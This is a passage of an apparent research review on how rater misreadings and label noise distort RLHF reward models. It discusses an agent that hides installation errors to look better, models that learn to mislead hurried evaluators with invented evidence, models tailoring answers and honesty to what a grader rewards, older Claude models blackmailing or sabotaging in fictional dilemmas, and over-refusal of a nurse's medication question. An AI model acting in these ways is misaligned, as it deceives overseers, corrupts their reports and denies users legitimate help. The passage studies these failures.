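Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, compared three kinds of label noise by training language models with DPO. They treated a large reward model's labels as correct, then corrupted them by flipping labels at random, by making a wrong label more likely when the two responses had similar scores, or by adding random errors to each response's score before comparing them. They adjusted all three methods to produce the same overall share of wrong labels, then counted how often the trained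 model's responses beat those of the starting model.

The three kinds of noise did similar harm at equal rates, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate of noise matters but not its type. Below 30 percent noise, an increase of 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45 percent of the labels were wrong.

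The conclusion holds for the three types of noise tested. In all of them, the better response in each pair remains the more likely winner as long as the overall noise rate is below 50 percent, and at worst the labels on close pairs become random. None of these types of noise depends on what the case says, and none can make raters favour the worse response in a whole class of cases, as misreading can. The experiment therefore offers little reassurance about misreading.

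### Experiments with errors that follow a pattern

Wu swapped 30 percent of the labels in two other ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Swapping the large-margin pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. The smaller model disagreed with the clean model on 40 percent of test pairs after the small-margin swap, compared with 23 percent after the large-margin swap.

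Gao and colleagues found that errors concentrated in close pairs did no extra harm, which seems to contradict this result, but their experiment was less extreme. They made the labels of close pairs unreliable, whereas Wu reversed every label in the selected group. His reward model was therefore trained on labels that consistently favored the wrong response in that group, as it would be if raters shared a strong misreading.

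Wu suggests that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. The two formulas can't be used to confirm this, because they treat pairs separately and would predict a complete reversal in either group. The difference must come from how the model generalises between pairs. This difference could make misreading especially harmful when the responses are nearly equal in quality, though Wu's swaps were unrelated to what raters understood.

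In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) report a sharper contrast between random and patterned errors. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on HH and flipped labels either at random or by response length, so that the corrupted labels favoured shorter responses. They used DPO, which implicitly scores a response by how much more probable training has made it. Reward accuracy is the share of test pairs that this score ranks correctly.

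| Share of labels flipped | Reward accuracy with random flips | Reward accuracy with length-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

When a tenth of the labels were flipped, random errors lowered accuracy by one percentage point and length-dependent errors lowered it by nearly twelve. The larger drop may be partly due to chance, since accuracy recovered to 54.3 percent when the researchers doubled the number of length-dependent flips. Two other training methods in the same experiment lost only about four points when 10 percent of the labels were flipped.

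The difference is more consistent at higher flip rates. With 40 percent of the labels flipped by length, the three methods scored between 44.9 and 52.0 percent, compared with 57.0 to 59.8 percent for random flips. One of them, a training loss designed to tolerate noise, fell below 50 percent once a fifth of the labels were wrong, so it ranked the worse response higher more often than not even though most of the labels were correct. Such a reversal is possible for a particular pair under the misreading formula before half the labels are wrong, but not under the random-flip formula.

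Length-dependent flips resemble misreading in that they depend on the content and consistently favor one kind of response. But the bias towards short responses applies everywhere, and a reward model can learn it as a simple general rule. Raters who skip system messages make errors only where the system message matters. To repeat those errors, a reward model would have to learn to ignore the system message or to predict which responses appeal to people who haven't read it.

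Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, use a mathematical description that covers both. They treat the labels in a dataset as a mixture, in which a share ε_i of the labels follows bias i and the rest follow the preference the developer wants:

p_obs = (1 − Σε_i)p* + Σε_i p_i

Here p* is the probability that the desired preference picks a given response, and p_i is the corresponding probability under bias i. The misreading formula has the same form but only one bias, which has share m and the preferences of someone judging the imagined case. Afzali and colleagues tested biases towards longer and more harmful responses. When they raised the share of labels that favoured harmful responses from 5 to 15 percent, the harmfulness score of a model trained with ordinary DPO rose from 3.51 to 3.67. They didn't include a model trained on uncorrupted labels in the comparison,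 so we can't tell from it how much damage the initial 5 percent did.

Systematic errors can also be nearly harmless. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used ratings on a seven-step scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", to train reward models that learn the boundaries between steps. In one test, they moved labels by one step, as a consistently generous or strict rater might. Even when they moved every label, the average score on RewardBench stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original data. Replacing 25 percent of labels with random ones did no damage, but performance gradually declined at higher rates.

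A shift of one step changes how strongly a label favours a response but rarely changes which response it favours, and the learned boundaries can absorb the shift if it is consistent. Such a shift is closer to mistaking nurses for pharmacists than to mistaking them for people at risk. An error matters if it changes the order of the responses, and in the formula the sign of d′ determines whether it does.

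All these researchers altered labels artificially. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead combined real labels from the helpful and harmless parts of HH, where raters had answered different questions. A reward model trained on both parts gets no information about which question a label answers, just as reward models get none about which labels come from raters who skipped the system message.

The researchers tested three reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one.

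| Labels used for training | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless part only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both parts | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Helpful part only | 52.4% | 72.6% |

Adding harmlessness labels to the helpful part lowered the reward model's accuracy on helpfulness by 4.4 points and halved its preference for harmful responses on the jailbreak prompts. A developer who looked only at the accuracy figure might miss the second effect. Adding helpfulness labels to the harmless part made the reward model almost seven times as likely to prefer a harmful response.

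This experiment shows with real labels that a reward model trained on answers to two different questions can learn a compromise between the two, and that the effect may be concentrated in prompts that ordinary test sets rarely contain. However, none of the raters had misread anything, and the two groups judged different conversations.

Researchers have studied the same distinction in reinforcement learning where a program, called a verifier, checks whether an answer is right. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a verifier for arithmetic problems. Random errors mostly slowed learning. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", performance fell almost to zero because the model learned to write Python-like code and give an arbitrary number as its output. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such systems in *Checking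 the Checkers* and also conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

That experiment is only loosely parallel to misreading, because its model could trigger the verifier's error at any time by writing a word, whereas a chatbot can't control whether a hospital's system message mentions nurses. The chatbot can still learn to write the kind of response that raters prefer when they have missed that mention.

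In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), people's labels contradicted the programmed reward 60 percent of the time in one simulated robotic hand task and 55 percent in another. Random labels would contradict it about half the time. Unless chance explains the excess, the raters were following some standard that conflicted with the reward. They may have misunderstood the task or valued something in the movements that the reward function left out.

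None of these experiments uses preference data with real misreadings. To test their effect directly, researchers could give raters cases that contain an easily missed fact and check who understood it. They could then train reward models on different mixtures of labels from raters who knew the fact and raters who missed it, and see whether the preference reverses near the rate the formula predicts. Hiding the fact from some raters would be easier and might produce similar labels, but people who never saw a line may judge somewhat differently from people who skimmed past it.

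### Why test accuracy can miss the fault

Wu corrupted the training labels but not the test labels. Developers usually collect one set of labels and hold part of it back for testing, so if raters misread a certain kind of case in the training data, they probably misread it in the test data too. When Song and colleagues had Gemini look for faulty labels in HH, it rejected a similar share of the labels in random samples from the training and test data.

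In the earlier dataset, a tenth of the cases resemble the hospital case, and raters misread those cases 45 percent of the time. We assume that careful raters would favour the better response with a margin of 1.5 in every pair. Suppose two reward models both rank the responses correctly in the other nine tenths of the cases. In the hospital cases, one has learned the raters' mistake and prefers the crisis line, while the other prefers the answer about medicines.

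| Reward model | Accuracy on test labels with the same misreadings | Accuracy on careful raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the crisis line | 78.9% | 75.4% |
| Prefers the answer about medicines | 78.3% | 81.8% |

On the ordinary test set, the faulty model scores 0.6 points higher than the correct one. On the hospital cases, it matches 53 percent of the labels, while the correct model matches only 47 percent. On labels from careful raters, the correct model scores more than 6 points higher. A developer who chose between them by accuracy on the ordinary test set would pick the faulty one and have no reason to suspect a problem.

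Random flips in the test labels don't have this effect. If a model agrees with careful raters at a rate a, and chance flips a share e of the test labels, the measured accuracy is

e + (1 − 2e)a

If 10 percent of the labels were flipped at random, the two models in the table would score about 70.3 and 75.4 percent. Both scores are too low, but the better model still scores higher. With enough test pairs, a developer can therefore identify the better model despite random flips, but misread labels can lead to the wrong choice no matter how many pairs there are.

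Developers can't identify the fault from low test accuracy either, because close pairs and differences in taste also lower it. Here even a perfect model would match only 81.8 percent of careful raters' labels, because almost one in five careful raters prefers the other response. The misreadings lower the correct model's score by 3.5 points, a drop that a developer could easily attribute to a harder batch of prompts.

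Wu found that more sensitive statistical tests could detect the damage. He could detect even 10 percent corruption by comparing several reward models trained on corrupted labels with several trained on clean ones. With one model of each kind, a test detected 10 percent corruption 64 percent of the time and 20 percent corruption every time. But these tests need labels known to be clean, which for misreading means labels from raters who demonstrably understood the cases. A developer with enough of those labels could measure the reward model's accuracy on those cases directly.

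## From a distorted reward to a model's behaviour and values

A reward model affects users through the replies of the policy trained on its scores. If the reward model scores a reply that gives the crisis line above one that names the two medicines, the policy can raise its score by declining to answer the nurse's question, even though it receives the system message in full. The policy learns to give replies that suit the scenario the raters thought they were judging.

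### How optimisation magnifies a small error

If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and training runs to its optimum, the odds between two responses are

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

where π₀ gives the starting model's probabilities and π the trained policy's. Suppose the starting model names the medicines 80 percent of the time and offers the crisis line otherwise. With the learned margins from the hospital example, the trained policy behaves as follows:

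| Raters who misread the case | Labels for naming the medicines | Policy names them (β = 0.1) | Policy names them (β = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 58.7% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 51.0% | 85.4% | 96.4% |
| 45% | 47.1% | 55.6% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 43.3% | 20.9% | under 0.1% |

Only four labels in a hundred switch from one response to the other between the second and third rows. With the weaker penalty, this turns a policy that nearly always answers the nurse into one that almost never does. Optimisation can also hide misreading. When 30 percent of the raters have the wrong user in mind, the policy still answers nearly every time, so nobody testing it would suspect that they had misread the scenario.

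Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and a real policy can write more than two responses. It might learn to write one that asks for two paragraphs whether the user is safe and then names the medicines. Careful raters would find this response tiresome, but the others would tolerate it, so it could outscore both A and B.

### Policies that look better than they are

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches when evaluators don't see everything an AI system does. Let s be the full history of what happened and o the part the evaluator sees. The evaluator's belief, B(s′ | o), is the probability they give to each possible history s′ after seeing o. If G is the true value of a history, its perceived value is the average over what the evaluator thinks may have happened:

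G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′)

If comparisons are unlimited and each history always looks the same to the evaluator, ordinary RLHF learns G_obs instead of G. It therefore selects the policy that looks best to the evaluator.

That policy can go wrong in two ways. In deceptive inflation, it raises its perceived value while making the evaluator overestimate it more than they would overestimate the truly best policy. In overjustification, it reduces how much the evaluator underestimates it, but at a cost in true value. Neither definition requires any intent to deceive. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy RLHF selects is not truly optimal, and the truly best policy is not the one that looks best, the selected policy must show at least one of these faults. The reason is simple arithmetic:

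perceived value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

A policy that looks better than the best one while being worse must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

Their main example is an AI agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for computing on graphics chips. It can run the CUDA command normally or with an instruction that suppresses error messages. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log has no entry for CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error.

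The drivers alone are worth 1, and a complete installation is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4, or −5 if the agent hid the error. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed, and that an evaluator who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a hidden failure. This evaluator values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5), or −2.

| What the agent does | True average value | Perceived average value |
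|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the agent that hides its errors, because a hidden failure looks to the evaluator like a reward of −2 and a visible one like −4. It would select the agent that logs errors honestly only if the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

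A very suspicious evaluator causes a different problem. If only one in ten attempts to install CUDA succeeds, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But an evaluator who is 90 percent sure that silence hides a failure values a silent log at −4.4. An agent that tries to install CUDA and shows any error gets an average value of −2.5, so RLHF selects that agent. This is overjustification, since the agent makes an attempt it should have skipped in order to show that it isn't hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues also ran both examples with a simulated evaluator, and ordinary RLHF chose these same two policies.

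### From hidden information to misread information

The raters in the nurse example could see everything, including the system message. The theorem still applies to them because it allows the evaluator to hold any belief, even one that the visible material contradicts. The thresholds from the installation example don't apply to them, because the evaluator in that example considers only histories that could have produced the log, which rules out misreading.

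In the hospital example, careful raters value response A at 1.5 and raters who misread the case value it at −3, while both groups value response B, the crisis line, at 0. A policy that switches from A to B avoids the second group's underestimate but gives up true value, so this refusal is a case of overjustification. If the misreading had made raters overvalue B instead of undervaluing A, the same refusal would count as deceptive inflation. Preference labels on the pair depend only on the margin between the two values, so we can't tell from them which error occurred.

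Lang and colleagues describe one evaluator who is unsure what happened, whereas a group of raters may contain some who are certain of the truth and others who are certain of something false. Mild doubt in every rater can distort the preference more than firm error in a third of them. A single rater who thinks there is a one-third chance that the user is at risk values A at (2/3) × 1.5 + (1/3) × (−3) = 0 and is already indifferent between A and B. In a divided group, the preference reverses only when 41 percent of raters have misread the case.

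The agent in the example also creates the gap in the evaluator's knowledge, whereas a chatbot can't make raters skip a system message and can only cater to those who do. A chatbot has more influence over how raters read its own responses. If raters tend to skip the end of a long answer, a policy could score well with answers that start strongly and get much worse later, much as the agent scores well with its silent log.

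### An experiment on raters' beliefs

Lang and colleagues assume that beliefs shape preferences. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing what people believed while asking them about the same material. Participants compared pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. The driving was always legal, but in each pair the car drove faster in one video and more cautiously in the other. Before the comparisons, one group watched the car overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing.

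People who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than people who had seen the safe overtaking. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that had watched nothing. Only 146 of the 259 participants passed the quality checks, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. Even so, because participants were randomly assigned, this is direct evidence that a belief about the situation can change a preference label.

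Nothing in a pair of videos showed how well the car would drive after training, so the participants hadn't misread them. But a mistaken belief about how well an agent will perform can still harm the policy. Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent that sometimes moved at random in a simulated grid with a cliff, using labels from a simulated rater whose assumptions about that randomness varied. When the agent moved at random half the time, its average return was −8.45 if the rater assumed perfect control and −7.36 if the rater assumed the right amount of randomness. The agent trained on labels that assumed perfect control walked too close to the edge. Accurate beliefs didn't always give the best result. With 10 percent random moves, the average return was 3.11 with labels that assumed perfect control and 1.47 with accurate ones.

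They also prove a limit on the loss in a simplified setting with noiseless labels. If the rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ). Here γ, which is between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one. If γ is 0.9, an error of 1 could cause a loss of up to 10, because the agent may repeat the bad action every time it returns to the same situation.

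### Evaluators with three minutes to read

A much-cited experiment seemed to show that ordinary RLHF had taught a language model to exploit hurried readers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model questions about passages from QuALITY, a reading test by Pang and colleagues. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers then trained it with one of two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on people's judgments of arguments about such passages.

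Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long and would take most people around 15 minutes to read. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. The reward in that task was calculated automatically from whether the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

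| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the specialised reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented or selectively chosen evidence. An evaluator who believed an invented quotation came from the passage had misread the case, since a search of the passage would have shown that the quotation wasn't there. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set.

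Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) were trying to build on the experiment when they found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. The model usually lacked the information to determine the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could improve little besides how convincing the argument sounded.

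Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model after restoring the full passages, switching to the newer Llama 3.1 and letting the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text wasn't the only reason for the original result. They reran one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. The cuts in the programming task were milder, and they doubt that these explain most of the effect there.

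The original team replies in the forum version of the critique that it withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. It adds that popular training software often shortens inputs. The critics answer that the paper mentions neither choice and presents its set-up as standard practice.

Both sides' accounts make the experiment more relevant to misreading and less relevant to RLHF as developers normally practise it. A reward model that isn't given the passage scores answers like a rater who never read it. The original result therefore fairly represents training on scores that completely ignore the facts of the case. In the corrected version, the reward model had learned from ordinary chatbot users, some of whom had surely misread things, and training still made the model much more accurate. A moderate amount of misreading in the labels evidently doesn't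 have to teach a model to mislead.

### Refusing the nurse

A chatbot that declines the nurse's question shows over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A familiar example is refusing to tell a programmer how to "kill" a running process.

Labels from raters who misread the case are one of several plausible causes of this habit, but no published experiment appears to have traced a chatbot's refusals to such labels.

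Some of the other possible causes of over-refusal are better documented, such as Anthropic's early instruction to choose the more harmless response, and the AI raters that marked models down for explaining CPR. Gaps in the training data could also lead to over-refusal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of Anthropic's harmlessness training environments in which most conversations contained a harmful request or an attempted jailbreak, with either no system message or a short, simple one. A model trained only on these would have little reason to learn that a system message can make an alarming question routine, even if every label were correct. The researchers added longer and more varied system messages, some of which tried to make a harmful request look acceptable, but measured other kinds of misbehaviour, not over-refusal.

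A developer could look for signs of misreading by changing where the reassuring fact appears. In one version of the test, the system message identifies the users as nurses, and in another the user mentions it in the same sentence as the question. If raters tend to overlook system messages, a policy trained on their labels should refuse more often in the first version, while a policy that merely reacts to alarming words should refuse about equally in both. A higher refusal rate in the first version wouldn't prove misreading, since a model may rely less on system messages for unrelated reasons, but equal rates would be evidence against it.

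### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also learn to work out what its grader will reward, which is more general than a refusal habit. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one test, they asked a late version for a random odd number, alongside a stray block of data suggesting that the grader rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4.

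To measure the tendency, they trained two copies of each version on invented documents such as articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents said that graders reward a compact style of Python code and that users prefer something else, such as ordinary loops. The second copy's documents said the reverse. The score is how much more often the first copy writes compact code than the second does. If the first does so 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the model leans towards the grader by 50 percentage points. A model that followed the users' wishes would have a negative score.

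The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late versions, while preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The late version's honesty also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool but could finish the task only by using it. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that another group had trained to cheat its graders. The gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

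If the grader misreads cases, a model of this kind could learn to exploit the errors. For example, if it learned that graders ignore system messages, it might refuse the nurse during training and answer her once it believed a more careful grader was watching. A model that had simply learned to refuse questions about dangerous medicines would refuse her both times, so the raters would see no difference between the two models during training. However, none of the graders in the experiment misread anything, and the invented documents stated the graders' preferences outright. It remains an open question whether a model can infer a grader's blind spots from the grader's scores and then act on them.

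### Whether the behaviour spreads and lasts

A habit of refusing one kind of question isn't yet a value. It would be closer to one if the model showed the same excessive caution in unrelated situations and kept it through later training.

Kutasov and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on what makes trained behaviour carry over to new situations. They worked on older Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed or sabotaged people in fictional dilemmas. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well on the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit, an improvement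 that training on dilemmas like the test's had not produced.

Preference labels contain no reasons, so a misread label might teach little more than a narrow habit. A written explanation, such as the self-criticisms in the 2022 constitutional method, could do more harm. If the model mistook the nurse for a patient and explained at length why such users need protection, training on that explanation might change its behaviour more broadly than training on a bare "B" would. This is speculation by analogy with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who tested only good reasons.

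They do report one faulty score that affected training. When they used scores from Anthropic's preference model to select examples of good behaviour, the results were even worse than with their first selection method. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated for such dilemmas, but they don't explain why, so misread labels are only one possible cause. They also considered whether mistaken incentives in training had caused the original blackmail, and concluded that the main cause was a lack of relevant safety training.

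Models that had first learned from documents about Claude's constitution kept their advantage through further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. But Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If deliberate, well-designed training often fails to generalise, an accidental lesson from a few misread cases probably fails even more often, although raters who share a misreading could repeat the lesson thousands of times.

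The path from a misreading to a lasting value therefore has several links, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A rater's false belief changes the label | Shown for beliefs about a car's abilities; inferred for misread cases |
| One-sided label errors change the reward model | Shown with labels that researchers altered on purpose |
| The policy exploits scores that ignore the facts | Shown when the reward model never received the passage |
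| Misread labels make chatbots refuse harmless requests | Inferred |
| The resulting habit spreads to other situations and lasts | Shown for some deliberate training; inferred for misread labels |

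## Preventing, finding and correcting misread labels

Developers can address misreading before a rater judges a case, while the rater is choosing, or after the label is stored. Acting early takes less effort, because a rater with the case still open can correct a mistake in seconds, while someone who opens the dataset months later sees only which option the rater chose. Nobody appears to have measured how much any of these remedies reduces misreading in preference data, so the evidence comes from related tasks and from experiments on wrong labels in general.

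### Before the rater judges

One remedy is to move the decisive facts next to the responses. In the hospital case, the line about nurses would appear directly above responses A and B instead of forty lines earlier.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how much such help should contain. Their raters judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, some with help from an AI assistant. On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least sure of its verdict, unaided raters were right 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for raters who saw its search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages. Also showing the assistant's reasoning and verdict brought no significant gain, because raters followed the assistant whether it was right or wrong.

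A rating page should probably follow the same rule by quoting the line about nurses word for word and letting the rater draw the conclusion. The comparison is loose, because these raters were checking claims against the web, not reading a case. Quotations also stopped helping once the pool of raters had gained practice. By then, showing raters the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate than giving them no help.

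At a minute per prompt, a person would have needed 550 hours to choose the decisive lines in InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts. A developer could have a model choose them instead, but if the model leaves out a decisive line, such as the one about nurses, most raters will probably overlook it, including some who would otherwise have noticed it.

Explaining unfamiliar terms and supplying missing background take similar work. *Contextualized Evaluations* reports that added context raised agreement between evaluators by 3 to 10 percentage points. Neither helps a rater who doesn't read the added text.

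Clear instructions also help, but they can be too detailed. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend practice rounds in which raters can ask questions, short tasks, and a small pilot whose disagreements the researchers examine before collecting the real data. They also warn against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively. They cite a university project on television violence that pursued agreement so intently that it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. This suggests that instructions for preference data should be exact about facts, such as which box on the page describes the users, and leave more room for judgment about what counts as helpful.

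Raters could also answer three questions about the case before they see the responses: who is asking, what information the case gives about them, and what is at stake. A good answer for the hospital case would be "a nurse, on a service for hospital staff, and a wrong answer could harm a patient". The order matters because response B mentions a crisis line, which could suggest to raters that the user is in crisis. The closest evidence is research cited by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to make an initial decision before seeing it.

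In the second round of Jain and colleagues' experiments, raters completed about 14 ratings an hour, or roughly one every four minutes. If writing the description added half a minute to each rating, they would produce roughly a tenth fewer labels. The description can also leave out the misread fact, or raters can have a chatbot write it. AI raters can write one with little extra computation, but they may still apply the wrong standard to facts they have read correctly, as they did with altered safety policies.

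### While the rater is choosing

When both responses are bad, a rater who must pick one may do little more than guess. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding a "both are bad" option, which their own annotators had. Of the pairs that most annotators called bad, the researchers attributed 39 percent to harmful suggestions in both responses and 36 percent to false or irrelevant content in both.

Raters should have separate buttons for "Unclear" and "I lack the knowledge" because the two problems need different fixes. A developer can rewrite an unclear case or keep both answers, but should send a pharmacology question that the rater can't judge to a pharmacist. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes another way to handle unclear cases, which is to let raters tick every answer they find reasonable. If the hospital's service were open to both nurses and patients,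 a rater could tick both A and B, whereas a forced choice would hide that both were defensible.

Developers get fewer labels when they offer these options. Raters will probably use them most on long or specialised cases, so a developer who drops those answers will have less data on the cases that are hardest to read. Raters also need permission to use these options. Jain and colleagues offered "Can't confidently assess" but asked raters to avoid it and counted it as wrong. That is reasonable in an accuracy test, but a contractor who loses pay for choosing it will guess instead.

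A rater who confidently misreads a scenario has no reason to press any of the three buttons. For example, a rater who has skipped the system message thinks the case is clear, B is good, and no special knowledge is needed.

### Choosing which labels to check again

Reading every case a second time would roughly double the cost of the data, so developers need some way to choose.

| Reason for a second check | Misreadings it can find | Misreadings it misses |
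|---|---|---|
| Raters disagree | Those that only some of the raters made | Those that all of them made |
| The label arrived faster than anyone could have read the case | Those caused by skimming | Those of slow readers, or of anyone who left the page open |
| The rater's description conflicts with a reference reading | Any that the description reveals, even if every rater made them | Those about facts that either text omits, or that the reference reading shares |

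A developer who checks only the cases where raters disagree can miss most of the misread ones. In the earlier example of 150 cases with an easily missed line, if 80 percent of raters miss the line and two raters judge each case, they will disagree on about 48 cases and agree on the wrong response in another 96.

A reference reading is a short account of the case by someone who has time to read it properly. Each case needs only one, which can be used for every rater who judges that case. It is the only one of the three methods that can expose a misreading shared by all the raters. The second check should begin with a neutral question about who the user is. Developers should also keep the original label so they can compare it with the new one and see whether the misreading changed the verdict.

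Checking raters instead of labels can also miss misreadings. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring whether raters give the same label when they see a case again, because an expert may have different tastes from a perfectly careful rater. In the paper's model, a rater either judges a case carefully or flips a coin. If a rater pays attention to 80 percent of cases and always repeats a considered choice, the two labels will match in 0.8² + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8²) = 82 percent of cases. The labels of a rater who skips every system message but is otherwise careful will match in 100 percent of cases.

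An AI rater's confidence can also be used to choose which cases people review. Jain and colleagues sampled their AI rater's verdict 50 times per sentence and sent the sentence to people if no more than 62 percent of the usable verdicts agreed. People judged only 15 percent of the sentences, and the combined labels were 89.3 percent accurate, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI rater alone and 80.6 percent for a majority of people. When people also saw the quoted evidence, the combined labels' accuracy rose to 91.3 percent. But if an AI rater overlooks the nurses in all 50 samples, it will look certain, and the sentence will never be sent to people who could correct the mistake.

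### Source-Aware Cleaning

Yeh and colleagues turned their audit of HH into an automatic cleaning method, Source-Aware Cleaning. Eight reward models first score both responses in every pair. The method then treats the labels as follows:

1. If none of the eight models agrees with a label, it reverses the label, because the audit had found many clear mistakes in this group.
2. If one to three models agree and the pair comes from the harmless part of the dataset, it deletes the pair, because both responses are often bad.
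3. It keeps all other labels, including those that probably reflect differences in taste.

The first step changes about 7 percent of the labels, and the second removes about 8 percent of the pairs. Running the eight models took at most 55 hours of GPU time, which costs far less than having people reread 160,000 cases.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B by DPO on the original and the cleaned data, then used GPT-4o, a version of GPT-4, to compare the two models' responses to 100 test prompts. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval of about 68 to 85 percent. Because ties count as successes, this rate would be above 50 percent even if the two models were equally good.

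It is less clear that the method's finer distinctions helped. Responses from the model trained on the original data averaged 5.30 on a separate reward model. The average was 7.32 after Source-Aware Cleaning and 7.40 after reversing every label that three or fewer models supported, regardless of cause. The researchers also report that accuracy in predicting preferences rose from 72 to 83 percent, but each model appears to have been tested on its own dataset's test labels. Labels that agree with reward models are probably easier to predict, whether or not they are right.

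A cleaning method that relies on models can also add the models' own misreadings to the data. If all eight reward models have learned to prefer the crisis line, the first step reverses the careful rater's label for A and leaves the mistaken labels unchanged. GPT-4o might miss these errors if it also favours the crisis line.

*Clean First, Align Later*, a follow-up that compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, suggests that deleting suspect labels is safer than reversing them. Its most consistent method deletes a label when more than half of six reward models disagree with it. In the main experiment, this raised the trained model's average reward on all four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, the average rose from 6.3 to 8.5, but reversing the same labels lowered it to 3.2. When the researchers read 50 of the suspect pairs from HelpSteer2, they found many vague or incomplete prompts,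 for which neither ranking of the responses made much sense, and some labels that were already correct.

However, if the committee shares the misreading, deletion removes the careful raters' labels. If 47 percent of the labels on the hospital case favour A and the committee favours B, the method deletes that 47 percent and leaves only labels for B, the crisis line.

### Training losses that allow for wrong labels

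Instead of changing the labels, a developer can change the penalty used in training. Let ℓ(t) = −log σ(t) be the ordinary penalty when the margin in favour of the rater's choice is t. Several alternatives have the form

loss = u × ℓ(t) + v × ℓ(−t)

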